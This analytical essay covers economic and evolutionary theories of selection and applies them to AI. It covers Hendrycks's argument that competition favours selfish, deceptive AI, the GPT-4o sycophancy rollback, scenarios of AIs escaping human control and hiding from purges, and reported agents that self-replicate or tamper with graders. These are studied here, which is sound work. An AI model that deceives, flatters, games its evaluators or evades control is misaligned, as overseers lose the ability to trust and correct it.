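Even long survival can be due to luck rather than foresight. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players passed the game on to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. The fact that a firm has lasted a century is therefore little evidence about its managers unless one knows how many firms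 started and what risks they took.

Alchian believed that managers imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is why so many firms in an industry use the same mark-ups and accounting ratios. In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. A firm that copies a rival badly may accidentally find something better, which others then copy.

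The scheme separates the chance that someone tries a course of action from the chance that it succeeds once tried. Foresight links the two, because managers mostly try what they expect to work. Alchian accepted this link but doubted that it is strong enough to bring firms to the best available action.

### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two things compared have enough in common, and that organisms and firms do not. People run firms to make money. A theory that ignores this motive omits a main cause of what firms do, and treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained.

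Penrose also thought that evolutionary language makes the growth of large firms look natural and even inevitable, which distracts from questions of ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller's remark that a large business grows like a prize rose, which blooms only if someone sacrifices the buds around it. (Rockefeller called this a law of nature, but a gardener who removes buds is practising planned selection.)

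Edith Penrose's most difficult question for Alchian was why firms would compete, as his argument assumes, if their owners weren't seeking profits. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian answered in 1953 that she had confused the profits firms intend with the profits they realise, and that only realised profits determine survival.

Alchian's answer explains which firms survive, but not where their designs come from or how quickly better ones appear. Penrose was right that motives matter for those two questions. In the Chicago example, travellers who could find out where the petrol was would all take the right road at once, and almost nobody would run out. Penrose later grew more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

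### Whether selection produces profit maximisers

In 1953 Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that Alchian had attacked. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, Friedman allowed that managers might decide by habit or "random chance". A firm would prosper and expand if their behaviour happened to match what a profit maximiser would do, and lose resources otherwise. Economists could therefore make predictions as if every firm maximised profits. This is a much stronger claim than Alchian's, since the best of several competing firms may still fall well short of maximising profits.

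Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Sidney Winter's 1964 critique of Friedman's argument as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which markets could select maximisers. For that to happen, some firms must behave as maximisers to begin with, use their profits to expand, and keep behaving the same way as they expand. Rivals that don't know why a firm succeeds may also be unable to copy it.

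Winter's deeper objection was that selection acts only on what firms do in the conditions that arise. Suppose one firm always sets its price 40% above its costs, while another calculates the most profitable price each year. As long as the best mark-up is 40%, the two firms earn the same and selection favours neither. If a new tax changes the best mark-up to 25%, only the second firm adjusts. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of such changes, and past selection gives them no reason to expect the first firm to respond as a profit-maximising firm would.

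Firms that maximise profit may not be the best survivors. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can get ahead of its rivals by lowering its own profit if that lowers theirs more. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the number of units they sell between them. If each sells 4, the price is 4 and both earn 16, which is the most either can earn while the other sells 4. If one firm then sells 5, the price drops to 3. That firm now earns 15 and its rival earns 12, so the firm that gave up profit is more likely to survive if survival depends on earning more than the rival.

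### Routines and inertia

If markets don't select maximisers as such, they may select ways of working. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) bases its theory on routines, the regular procedures by which a firm makes things, sets prices or hires people. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning staff can use it but can't fully write it down. Routines therefore persist and are hard for rivals to copy exactly. When a firm's results disappoint, it searches for a better routine, with uncertain success, and the market then favours some of the new routines over others.

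From 1977 onwards, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that most organisations cannot change their core features as fast as their surroundings change. A firm has sunk money into equipment, its departments defend their budgets, and its customers expect it to continue as before. In 1984 they added that selection produces inertia, because customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably, and organisations become reliable by repeating the same procedures. On this view, an industry changes mainly because new organisations replace old ones.

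There is some evidence that changing quickly can put a firm at a disadvantage. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a study by Pontikes and Barnett in which firms that rushed into a newly promising field of knowledge gained less from it in the market than firms with a long commitment to the field. A firm can also get stuck doing something customers no longer want because it has learned to do it very well. Most writing on management, however, assumes that capable managers notice a threat and change the firm in time.

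But replacement isn't reliable either. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competition among unchanging organisations took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early.

### Measuring adaptation and replacement

Economists can use productivity statistics to measure how much each process contributes. Adaptation by managers should raise productivity inside existing businesses, while replacement should raise an industry's productivity because productive businesses grow and unproductive ones shrink or close.

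*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) applied this idea to census data on American factories. There is ample scope for selection there. Each year in the United States, more than one job in ten disappears and more than one in ten is new, and only about a tenth of this turnover shifts jobs between industries. Productive plants tend to stay productive for years, and unproductive ones are more likely to close.

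Let s be a plant's share of its industry, p its productivity and P the industry average, with a subscript 0 for values at the start of the period. Foster and colleagues' preferred method splits the change in P into

Σ s₀·Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)·Δs + Σ Δp·Δs + net entry.

The sums cover the plants that stay open. The first is productivity growth within plants, weighted by their original shares. The second is the gain from shifting activity towards plants that were already productive. The third, or cross term, is positive if plants that improve also expand. Net entry is the gain from opening plants that are more productive than the original industry average and closing plants that were less productive. The split resembles the one in the Price equation, with plants in place of designs.

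A second method uses each plant's average share over the period, which merges the cross term into the other terms. The table covers 1977 to 1987, when multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and materials combined) rose by about 10% and output per hour by about 21%.

| Measure and method | Within plants | Between plants | Cross term | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, starting shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
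| Multifactor productivity, average shares | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour, starting shares | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour, average shares | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

Improvements at existing plants therefore produced between half and three quarters of the growth, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about inertia. Hannan and Freeman could reply that a factory can become more productive without changing anything fundamental. Entry and exit still contributed more than a quarter of the growth, and that figure hardly depends on the method.

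The balance between adaptation and replacement depends on the length of the period studied. Plants that will close within a year employ around 2% of manufacturing workers, while plants that will close within ten years employ 28%. A comparison of consecutive years will therefore show mostly adaptation, even if much of the industry is replaced every decade. Replacement also matters more in recessions. When plants are weighted by their average shares, improvements within plants accounted for about half of multifactor productivity growth around downturns and about 80% in the boom of 1982 to 1987.

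When a company closes an old factory and opens a better one, however, plant-level statistics record an exit and an entry, although the company has simply redesigned itself. *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* found that new shops displacing much less productive ones accounted for virtually all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s. Much of this shift between shops took place within firms.

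### Why the estimates disagree

The studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed put the within-plant share of multifactor productivity growth at 23% to 100%. The range partly reflects real differences between countries and periods, but it also depends on the methods used.

Much of the difficulty in dividing productivity growth into changes within plants and shifts between them comes from the cross term. Suppose two plants each have half of an industry and a productivity of 1.0. One adopts a better process, reaches 1.5 and expands to 80% of the industry, while the other doesn't change. Average productivity rises to 1.4. If plants are weighted by their starting shares, 62.5% of the growth is within plants and 37.5% is in the cross term. If they are weighted by their average shares, 81% is within plants and 19% is between them. No division of the credit is uniquely correct, because the redesign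 made the expansion possible and the expansion increased the redesign's effect on average productivity.

The cross term's sign can also depend on whether shares measure employment or output. When American steelmakers moved from huge integrated works to smaller mills, many existing plants cut their workforces and became far more productive. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. These plants' shares of employment fell as their productivity rose, and the cross term for steel, measured with employment shares, was −23%. A plant that improves usually gains share when shares measure output. For American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982, the starting-share method attributes −9% of multifactor productivity growth to change within plants when it uses output shares, but 122% of growth in output per hour when it uses labour shares.

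Errors in the data can produce the same pattern. If a factory overstates its hours one year, its labour share looks too high and its output per hour too low. When the error disappears, the factory seems to have shrunk and improved at the same time. Averaging the shares reduces this problem but makes it harder to distinguish improvement from reallocation.

Later work disputes even the contribution of entry. Foster and colleagues compare a new plant with the industry average at the start of the decade, so they count some of the industry's general progress as a contribution of entry. Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, instead compare new firms with surviving firms at the same date. For Slovenian manufacturing over five years, they found that the older methods misstated the contributions of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points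 of productivity growth. The correction would matter for the American figures too, since new plants in 1987 were slightly less productive than surviving plants.

In *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2015) question the usual measure of reallocation. Two reviews covering 25 countries had found strong gains within plants and weak gains from reallocation. Nishida and colleagues argue that the method may be responsible, because it uses output per worker to estimate what one more worker would add. A highly automated plant can have very high output per worker even when another worker would add nothing.

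The newest studies have not settled the matter. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, show that applying the standard formulas to a sample of firms, as researchers commonly do, gives biased results, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results for India. Alais and Scott (2025), in *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics*, propose another method for French firms, which separates learning by surviving firms from the effects of firms opening and closing. Official registers also introduce errors, because a merger or a spin-off can look like a firm closing or opening.

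The balance between growth within firms and reallocation between them also seems to change over time, in different directions in different places. A VoxEU column describes a shift in Japan towards reallocation. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found that jobs had been moving between firms less and less since 2000 in all 19 European countries they studied. Employment also responded less to changes in a firm's productivity than it used to. This weakens selection on productivity, even if firms differ as much as before.

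### Why companies do not evolve as organisms do

Selection among firms can be strong without producing anything complicated. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that companies undergo selection but do not evolve cumulatively, because they don't copy themselves faithfully.

In organisms, each adaptation can build on earlier ones that have already spread. This is possible because DNA copies itself with only about one error per hundred million bases. A gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact when another gene arises that depends on it. But a company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who can't be copied. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations.

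Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. Competent companies are easier to find than incompetent ones, just as long-lived stars are easier to find than stars that soon exploded. But stars don't pass their longevity on, so nobody expects them to develop complex organs for burning longer.

If half of all companies fail in each generation, ten generations of failures can pick out one design in 1,024, or ten bits of information. Specifying how a modern company works takes far more. People supply nearly all of that information by thinking, and bankruptcies then add a few bits.

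Two readers of the essay raised good objections. One said that a dramatic outcome may need only a single step of selection. Among self-copying machines with an off switch, one with a broken switch could overrun the rest without evolving anything complex. The other said that companies copy successful ideas without having offspring. A third reader doubted that companies copy ideas very readily, since few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control between the 1930s and the mid-1980s.

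Yudkowsky's argument is a good account of where complicated designs come from, but it is much less reassuring about simple traits. A readiness to expand aggressively or to skip safety checks takes very few bits to specify, so a few bankruptcies could make it common.

### Firms made of software

Yudkowsky's main obstacle disappears if staff, managers and know-how are all software. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what AIs can do because they are digital. Their owners can copy them, merge them, or distil them (train one model to reproduce what another has learned).

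A company with an outstanding team could then open a second office with the same team, including the tacit knowledge that Nelson and Winter thought was so hard to copy. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel predicts that such firms will grow, coordinate, improve and undergo selection at unprecedented speed. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

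Faithful copying would satisfy only one of Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative evolution, which also needs many rounds of births and deaths. Customer turnover would still limit how quickly those rounds could happen. Suppose automated firms founded exact copies of themselves and competition closed half of all firms every quarter. Ten years of this would supply 40 bits of information, four times as much as in the earlier example but still very little compared with what a firm's design contains. Meanwhile, the AIs inside each firm could run thousands of tests. Deliberate redesign would therefore remain the source of nearly all complicated features, while selection could act on simple dispositions much faster than it does now.

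Copying can also leave selection with little variation to act on. If every firm in an industry rents its staff from the same AI developer, the firms may differ in their customers and debts but hardly at all in how their staff think. Competition among the firms would then do little to change the model they share.

One of Patel's readers objected that a company that replaces its engineers also removes the wages people use to buy things. Another asked why a human chief executive would stay in charge of AIs that had become far more capable, and expected the AIs to run the firm themselves. The second objection matters for selection because whoever is in charge decides which goals a firm's copies inherit.

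### Routines, goals, models and firms

Whole firms vary and survive at different rates, but they only weakly meet Lewontin's third condition, heredity, because most leave few descendants that resemble them. Routines meet it better because they spread when managers imitate a rival, hire its staff or open a new branch.

When firms imitate one another, a routine can disappear while the firms that used it survive. Suppose ten firms share a market equally and one finds a cheaper way of working. If the other nine copy it within a year, every firm survives with the same market share, but the share of the market served by the old routine falls from 90% to zero. If the nine can't copy it, they shrink and close, and the old routine disappears with them. In productivity statistics, the first case would appear as pure improvement within firms and the second as pure reallocation between them. A high within-firm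 share of productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that competition had little influence, because competition may have forced managers to redesign their firms.

A routine can also survive the failure of its firm. Rivals may hire the firm's engineers or buy its software from the receivers, and its methods then continue to spread under other names.

Owners' goals are partly protected from this selection, because the owners of a losing firm can adopt a rival's production methods without adopting its reasons for being in business. A firm that gives its profits to charity can copy a better assembly line and continue to give. But a firm grows more slowly when its owners take more money out, and economists such as Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, have studied whether markets favour some owners' preferences and beliefs over others. Goals that rule out the winning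 design are not protected. The AI company that refuses to sell a flattering model cannot copy a rival whose advantage is flattery unless it gives up that refusal.

Firms have been able to copy each other's routines with fairly little risk to their own goals, because the people who copy a routine remain the same people, with the same values. A fully automated firm might find that the best way to copy a rival's routine is to replace its own AI staff with the rival's model. The firm would keep its name, customers and owners, but the rival's model would do the work, with whatever values that model had.

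## Whether choosing AIs resembles breeding or natural selection

A firm that replaces its AI staff with a rival's model chooses that model deliberately, much as a farmer chooses a ram. Farmers' choices have made sheep useful and easy to manage. If the choices of companies and customers work the same way, AI models should also become more useful and manageable. But if those choices together act more like natural selection, the models that spread may be the ones best at preserving themselves, whatever their buyers intended.

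### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs a research organisation called the Center for AI Safety, expects the influence of natural selection to win out. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems differ, developers copy the more successful ones, and the systems compete for users and resources.
2. Competition among companies and among states weakens people's deliberate control over which systems spread.
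3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.

If all three are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning they pursue their own ends with little regard for people.

The first premise restates Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks's main critics accept it. Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with a story. Companies give AI agents goals and set limits, such as not breaking the law. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without an error they stop, because checking costs money. The companies then assign vaguer tasks, which the agents can do better with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. More cautious companies lose business to less cautious ones. Eventually AI systems run the development of new AI systems, and people have little influence over what the next generation is like.

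In the story, the third premise applies when a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, instead of telling it not to break the law. This agent has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus a few illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it gains whenever it does. Hendrycks argues that agents also gain by deceiving people, acquiring power and avoiding being switched off, so these traits can spread without anyone designing them.

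Having more options helps an agent only if it gains nothing from being limited. A law-abiding agent could grow faster than a law-breaking one if customers paid more for an agent they could trust, or if courts fined the owners of law-breaking agents heavily enough.

### Dogs and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection produces selfishness only under certain conditions, which AI development doesn't meet. They use the framework of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. Lewontin's conditions determine only whether a process counts as natural selection, while Darwinian spaces also show how closely it resembles the textbook cases. Each dimension of a space is one respect in which populations differ, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how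 far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck.

AI development differs greatly from the textbook cases in several ways. Engineers often change many things at once, and companies borrow so many ideas from each other that their lineages become tangled. Boudry and Friederich, however, give most weight to how much agents with foresight direct the process. Such agents can influence both which variants arise and which spread. Boudry and Friederich consider influence over what spreads more important, because it determines which traits succeed even if the variants arise at random.

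Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But people usually kill dogs that attack them, or at least don't breed from them, and most breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, but then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for unguided selection.

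This is a fair objection to any argument that infers selfishness directly from Lewontin's conditions. However, Hendrycks's second premise is that competition is weakening people's guidance. If so, AI development is moving towards the conditions in which selfishness evolves. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control people have and whether they will keep it.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Current AI models are more like dogs, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

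### Selection that nobody intends

Breeders don't always aim at the changes they cause. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to alter a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and breed from them. In one of his examples, two flocks of Leicester sheep from the same breeder's stock were bred pure for over fifty years. Neither owner wanted a new variety, but the flocks came to look like two different varieties. Darwin used such cases to lead readers from breeding to natural selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, argue that Darwin saw the similarity between the two as a generalisation from breeders' evidence, not just a helpful comparison.

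Unconscious selection resembles a market in that deliberate choices produce an unplanned result. It partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because animals tend to change in ways their owners like. But owners can select only for traits they notice. People who liked flat-faced dogs unintentionally produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model did well in the company's usual evaluations, and users who tried it in A/B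 tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The case gives some support to both sides. Approval favoured a trait that OpenAI didn't want, and OpenAI removed the trait once it noticed. It could do so quickly because it controlled the computers running every copy. If people had downloaded the model, OpenAI could not have recalled it. Also, no rival was taking customers by selling a more flattering model. Such competition would have made the reversal costly.

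The case also weakens Boudry's later argument, in *What Does AI Want?*, that a language model can't deceive in the biological sense because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. Deception evolves in animals because deceivers leave more offspring. But when a company trains a model on users' ratings, answers that please people shape the next version whether or not those answers are true. Misleading answers can then spread even if no model wants anything.

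Competition can also favour safety. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which had exposed serious failures in the airline's security. But passengers hear about crashes and want to avoid them, while a user who enjoys an AI's flattery may never notice the harm it does.

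### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. The researchers warn that selfish replication in such environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The programs evolved to include parasites and parasites of those parasites.

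They also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers have selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape their control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape.

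Attempts to delete a self-copying program could quickly select for copies that are better at hiding. Suppose a security team repeatedly purges such a program from the internet. Each purge removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a rare variant that hides better, and the population grows back between purges. The ratio of the variant to ordinary copies rises fiftyfold with each purge. If the variant starts as one in 10,000 copies, it makes up 20% of the population after two purges and 93% after three.

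In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of an answer that Quillette published in May 2026, Boudry doubts that selecting for ability makes a system harder to control. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs now far surpass the best human players without resisting anyone. The example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program's ability is confined to chess, whereas an agent that writes code and manages servers has the skills it would need to copy itself.

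Müller and colleagues also objected that many different people now copy, modify and select openly available models, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan. Because their preferences differed, dogs developed in many directions, so having many selectors should make it less likely that all AIs become selfish. People who choose models for fraud or cyberattacks are still breeders, and the harm comes from what they want. Having many selectors is reassuring only about traits on which they disagree. If nearly all of them prefer agents that need less supervision, that preference will shape the whole population despite their other differences.

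The debate continued in July. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. But a bad AI model can harm many more people than a bad dog can, because a company may run millions of copies of it. Suppose a model fails badly in one task out of 100,000. A trial of 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a model doing a hundred million tasks a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

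Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't attribute this ability to evolution, but they point out that it would allow a move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the model repository Hugging Face. Tampering with a grader undermines breeding even if no agent copies itself, because the scores no longer reflect what the breeder wants.

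Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators could check to see whether a deployed system might start to evolve by itself:

- It can create new instances without permission.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the ability to avoid detection.
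- It has access to the outside world, such as a browser or cloud computers.

An agent that saves its memories, rewrites its own prompts, works towards a score and uses a browser already has the other four properties. It remains in the breeder scenario only because someone else decides how many copies to run. That could change through theft or an accident, or if an owner lets agents rent computers with money they earn.

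Escaped AIs would not start out selfish. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long escaped AIs kept such traits would depend on whether the traits helped or hindered copying in the new conditions.

### When selection favours helpfulness

Helpfulness might survive without people deciding which AIs to copy, as long as AIs that help people leave more descendants. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution shows one way this could happen. A fraction f of a lineage's copies help people, and helping takes up a fraction c of the resources each would otherwise use to replicate. In a normal generation, helpful copies therefore replicate less than the others. But with probability p, something the whole lineage depends on fails, such as its shared weights or infrastructure,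 and copies then need someone to restore them.

Suppose that people restore only helpful copies and that the AIs can't restore themselves. After a failure, the lineage's size is proportional to f. In a normal generation its growth is proportional to 1 − cf. Leaving out constants, its average logarithmic growth is

p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − cf),

which is highest when f equals p/c (or 1, if p is larger than c). If a failure occurs in one generation out of twenty and helping costs 10%, selection favours lineages in which half of the copies help. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. Helpfulness works like insurance, so the lineage doesn't need to care about people.

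The table applies Lo and Zhao's general formula to the same example. Accuracy is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and the chance that they restore an unhelpful copy is one minus the accuracy. Self-restoration compares the number of copies the AIs can restore on their own with the number that people can restore.

| Accuracy of restoration | Self-restoration, relative to people's | Helpful share that selection favours |
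|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 75% | None | 3% |
| 100% | 20% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0% |

Below an accuracy of about 74%, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even if the AIs depend completely on people. Helpful AIs make people healthier or richer and so better able to maintain computers, but this isn't enough for selection to favour helpfulness, because unhelpful lineages share those benefits without helping.

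Selection can also remove the conditions that helpfulness depends on. If a lineage gets more protection from building its own backup systems than from spending the same resources on helping people, the helpful share that selection favours drops straight to zero. AIs' dependence on people can also weaken without new technology, because a growing number of AIs may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Checking which AIs deserve restoration takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the checking, those who leave it to others do better, and in the model the checkers gradually disappear.

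Rewards in normal times are more effective than help after failures. If the extra reward helpful copies receive on average makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. In the example, with 90% accuracy, this requires a reward worth 12.5% of what a copy normally earns. Customers who pay more for honest service could have this effect if they can recognise it.

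The favoured share may still be too small for people to survive. In one set of simulations, people needed at least 32% of AI activity to be helpful once AIs became very numerous. The AIs could partly restore themselves, and a larger human population could restore more of them. In 52% of 1,000 runs with the same starting point, human numbers and helpfulness rose together and the favoured share passed 32% within ten human generations. The runs differed only in when failures occurred. Early failures slowed the growth of the AI population, which gave people time to build their capacity to restore AIs.

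Direct control can raise helpfulness above the level that selection would otherwise favour, but the gain gradually fades after control ends unless people's responses continue to favour helpful AIs. Control can also fail while it is in place. Lo and Zhao conclude that when evaluations are imperfect, penalties must be strong enough to discourage unhelpful behaviour but not so strong that hiding it becomes the better strategy. As in Harris's model of deception, selection favours whatever gets past the evaluators.

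The insurance argument assumes that copies within a lineage behave differently from one another in the same generation, so that some are helping when a failure comes, but copies of one AI model may all behave alike. If they did, selection in Lo and Zhao's framework would nearly always favour helping all the time or never helping, rather than a mixture. The theoretical model also describes conditions under which helpfulness could spread, but doesn't estimate whether current AI systems meet them.

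### Breeding with an imperfect test

Even a breeder who fully controls copying has to know which variants to keep. In Eicher's simulation, each test question draws on a few of a model's beliefs, and their scores determine how many copies the model leaves. A belief's true value, the good or harm it does in the world, affects copying only to the extent that it correlates with the score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, so a belief can be deceptive without anyone intending to deceive.

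In the simplest version, with 50 runs for each setting, average fitness ended up at about 0.4 regardless of how closely scores correlated with true values. The average true value ranged from about zero with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. A breeder who saw only the scores could not have told these populations apart. With no correlation, the formula for the starting population makes a quarter of beliefs deceptive, and selection raised that share to 35%.

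Selecting more strictly on the same test made the population settle sooner, but between 19% and 21% of beliefs ended up deceptive whatever the strength of selection. A breeder who keeps only the top-scoring models therefore ends up with about as much deception as a more lenient one.

Another version drew beliefs from three clusters. Beneficial and harmful beliefs scored equally well on average, while neutral ones scored lower. When a tenth of the beliefs came from the harmful cluster, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Comparing 10% with 32% exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also scored well and did slight harm, so they counted as deceptive from the start. Still, the test favoured harmful beliefs over neutral ones. When all three clusters were equally common at the start, the average true value was about zero at the end.

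Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect deception in AI to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. In Eicher's simulation, deception does build up, because the test cannot distinguish harmful beliefs from beneficial ones and the designers therefore see nothing to correct. However, Eicher chose the correlations in the simulation, and nobody has measured how well real tests of AI models track the good or harm the models do.

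In the version that reduced deception, the evaluators were better and new questions could target beliefs that were common among successful models, missed by earlier questions, or associated with bad outcomes. To write questions about bad outcomes, developers have to find out what their models do after release, as OpenAI did when users complained about the flattery.

### What the breeding comparison requires

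Dog breeders could stop an aggressive dog from having puppies, they could see which dogs bit people, and they didn't want to be bitten. Comparing AI selection to dog breeding is reassuring only if someone controls which AI systems are copied, the tests track the trait that matters, and the people selecting want that trait.

Different AI systems fail to meet these requirements in different ways. OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o and didn't want it to flatter people, but it lacked a test for flattery. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of copying, however good its tests are. In a market, customers do much of the selecting, and a better test for flattery won't help if they prefer to be flattered.

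Selection can also resemble breeding for one trait of a model and natural selection for another. Developers can breed a model to write working code, which they want and can test, while competition for users makes it more flattering.

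## Whether agents that plan ahead can compete and keep their values

A company that dislikes flattery could sell a flattering model for now, build up its business, and return to candour once no rival can threaten it. If AI systems can postpone acting on all their values in this way, competition may determine how they behave for a long time without changing what they ultimately want.

### The argument for survival

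The argument that values can survive competition has four premises:

1. An agent that cares about the long run needs resources for almost anything it values, so it adopts whatever strategy wins the most resources.
2. It can carry out that strategy as well as any rival can.
3. Its successors keep its goals.
4. Competition eventually eases enough for the agent or its successors to spend what they have won on those goals.

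If all four are true, selection has no difference in behaviour to act on. Sidney Winter's two firms earned the same as long as the best mark-up stayed at 40%, although only one of them calculated it. Similarly, a lineage that wants to build hospitals and one that wants to build monuments would sell the same products, buy the same chips and grow equally fast, so the mixture of goals would not change.

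In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. He called it the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the proof shows that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then win with that strategy, since an extra mark never does any harm. Applied to AI, the assumption implies that agents with good values who start with 30% of the world's resources will end up with about 30% of the long-run influence. But the original proof works because both players have the same moves available and one player's gain is the other's loss, and neither condition has to hold outside a game.

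The assumption is about goals, not labour. A retired teacher can earn the market return on her savings without being able to run any of the companies whose shares she owns. Likewise, people may be unable to compete as workers in an economy of AIs, while AIs that pursue human goals compete well on their behalf. This requires someone to have aligned the AIs, and the question here is what happens after that.

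### What it costs to act on values early

An agent that diverts resources to its values while it is still competing loses some competitive strength, and this loss is its value cost. Suppose two lineages could both grow at 30% a year, compounded continuously, but one diverts 1% of its growth to its values and so grows at 29.7%. Its size relative to the other lineage then halves in about 231 years. If it diverts 10%, the halving takes about 23 years. In general, the halving time is ln 2/(c·g), where g is the growth rate without diversion and c is the fraction of growth diverted.

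| Growth diverted to values | Years for the odds to halve | Times the rival doubles in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,310 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 231 | 100 |
| 10% | 23 | 10 |

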